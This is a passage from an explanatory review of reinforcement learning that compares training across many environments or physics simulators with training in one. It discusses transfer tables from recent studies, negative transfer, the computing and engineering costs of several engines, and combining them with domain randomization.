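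Spreading a fixed amount of training data across more environments can also help. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 problems from four programming environments led to better results on mathematics tests than training on 20,000 from one. For agents that use tools, *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that performance improved as the number of training environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The paper describes the smaller second improvement as diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

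Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, looked at variety instead of number. They trained a model that takes images as input on one category of visual puzzles at a time, then tested it on unseen puzzles from all six categories. To measure how widely the training helped, they added up the improvements, in points out of 100, and ignored any losses. The fourth column leaves out the category used for training:

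| Training category | Puzzle types in category | Sum of gains | Sum of gains elsewhere | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 21 | 28.7 | 27.8 | none |
| Graphs | 23 | 23.6 | 23.5 | none |
| Puzzles | 23 | 28.6 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
| Logic | 17 | 27.2 | 18.2 | 0.1 |
| Cognition | 10 | 33.1 | 16.4 | none |
| Geometry | 8 | 17.1 | 10.5 | 3.4 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that varied categories transfer well and narrow ones badly, citing cognition as the best example and geometry as the worst. But half of cognition's total comes from improvement on cognition puzzles. Outside the training category, the gains roughly follow the number of puzzle types, so the number of types may explain the pattern just as well as variety does. Six categories are too few to separate the two explanations. The fourth column also somewhat disadvantages cognition, because cognition tests improved a lot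 under most kinds of training.

### Training that makes a policy worse elsewhere

The losses in the last column are examples of negative transfer, in which training on one task lowers performance on another. Geometry training lowered the score in the puzzles category by 3.4 points, nearly half of the starting 7.5. Meng and colleagues suspect that this training taught the model to read off an answer instead of working through several steps.

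Transfer between games was more uneven. Training on Minesweeper raised the score on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, from 0.3 to 45.3. Training on FrozenLake itself raised that score to 97.7 but lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses everywhere they looked in one set of experiments. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on one of four text environments and tested it on the other three. WebShop is a simulated online shop, Sokoban a box-pushing puzzle, ALFWorld a set of household tasks and SciWorld a simulated laboratory. The table shows success rates in the environments that were absent from the reinforcement learning:

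| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |

All 12 results were lower than the starting model's, even though success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. Realism did not predict which training environment did the least damage. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, preserved more of the model's ability in the simulated laboratory than training on the household tasks did. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments with long descriptions and long plans are better for training, but acknowledge that evidence from four environments is only indicative.

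Neither study trained a model on several of its categories or environments together. The results show that narrow training can do harm, which is a reason to add environments, but they don't show that joint training would have avoided that harm. In PolySim, joint training slightly reduced success in IsaacGym, from 100% when training with IsaacGym alone to 92.9% with all three engines.

### Reasons to stay with one simulator

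Training on several engines takes more computing time than training on one fast engine. One PolySim training iteration took 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym and 5.0 seconds with all three engines, because the faster engines wait for Genesis. Lei and colleagues emphasize that this is only 0.3 seconds more than Genesis takes alone. But in the same time, an engineer using only IsaacGym could run 2.4 times as many iterations, or use the extra time to train on a wider range of randomized parameters. The paper does not compare methods at equal training time.

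The engineering is also harder. Lei and colleagues had to match friction, contact settings, motor models, time steps and robot descriptions across the engines, and convert units and coordinate systems. They ran each engine as a separate process because the engines' software requirements conflict. A mistake in any of these steps, such as a joint limit in the wrong unit, adds a difference between the environments that is unrelated to physics but that the policy must still handle.

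Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their environments for training language models by hand. They had tried having leading language models write them, but the results often had ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators or answer checkers that broke on unusual answers. Liu and colleagues point out that simulators are expensive to build, and may be impossible to build for a company's private systems. An engineer training on real equipment may have no second environment, but can still alter recorded transitions.

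Adding engines also doesn't help with a structural error that they all share. Son and colleagues note that the training configurations for all four of their engines omit deformable bodies and backlash, the slack between gears. Interpolating between four simulations of a rigid body can't produce a soft one. In the cue example, the equivalent is two simulators that both contain the same misleading copy.

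An engine used for training can no longer serve as an unseen test. An engineer with two engines can train in both, or train in one and keep the other for testing. When few engines are available, keeping one for testing may be more useful, especially before an expensive hardware trial.

### Using both methods

Training in several engines can be combined with randomizing parameters. For the policies they ran on the real G1, Lei and colleagues trained in several engines and randomized the parameters in each. PaletteSim samples contact behaviour and physical parameters together. Using several engines varies the equations, while randomizing parameters covers uncertainty about the particular robot, such as its exact weight.

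The ranges may have to differ between environments. Zeng and colleagues give each environment its own top difficulty level, which rises by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level. This works like automatic domain randomization with a separate range for each environment. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment covered all of those levels but gave worse results for all four models.

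Perturbation can also repair some of the damage from training in only one environment. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes. For the model trained on WebShop, the average success rate in the other three environments rose from 13.3% to 17.7%. The gains were smaller after training on ALFWorld (from 16.8% to 17.9%) and Sokoban (from 22.3% to 23.6%). The added text changes what the model reads but not how the environment behaves, so this method is closer to visual randomization than to dynamics randomization.

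An engineer could also alter transitions recorded in several engines. If a robot's foot slips in only one engine, the records still contain that slip, and Queeney and Benosman's formula, which only scales recorded motion, can lengthen or shorten it.
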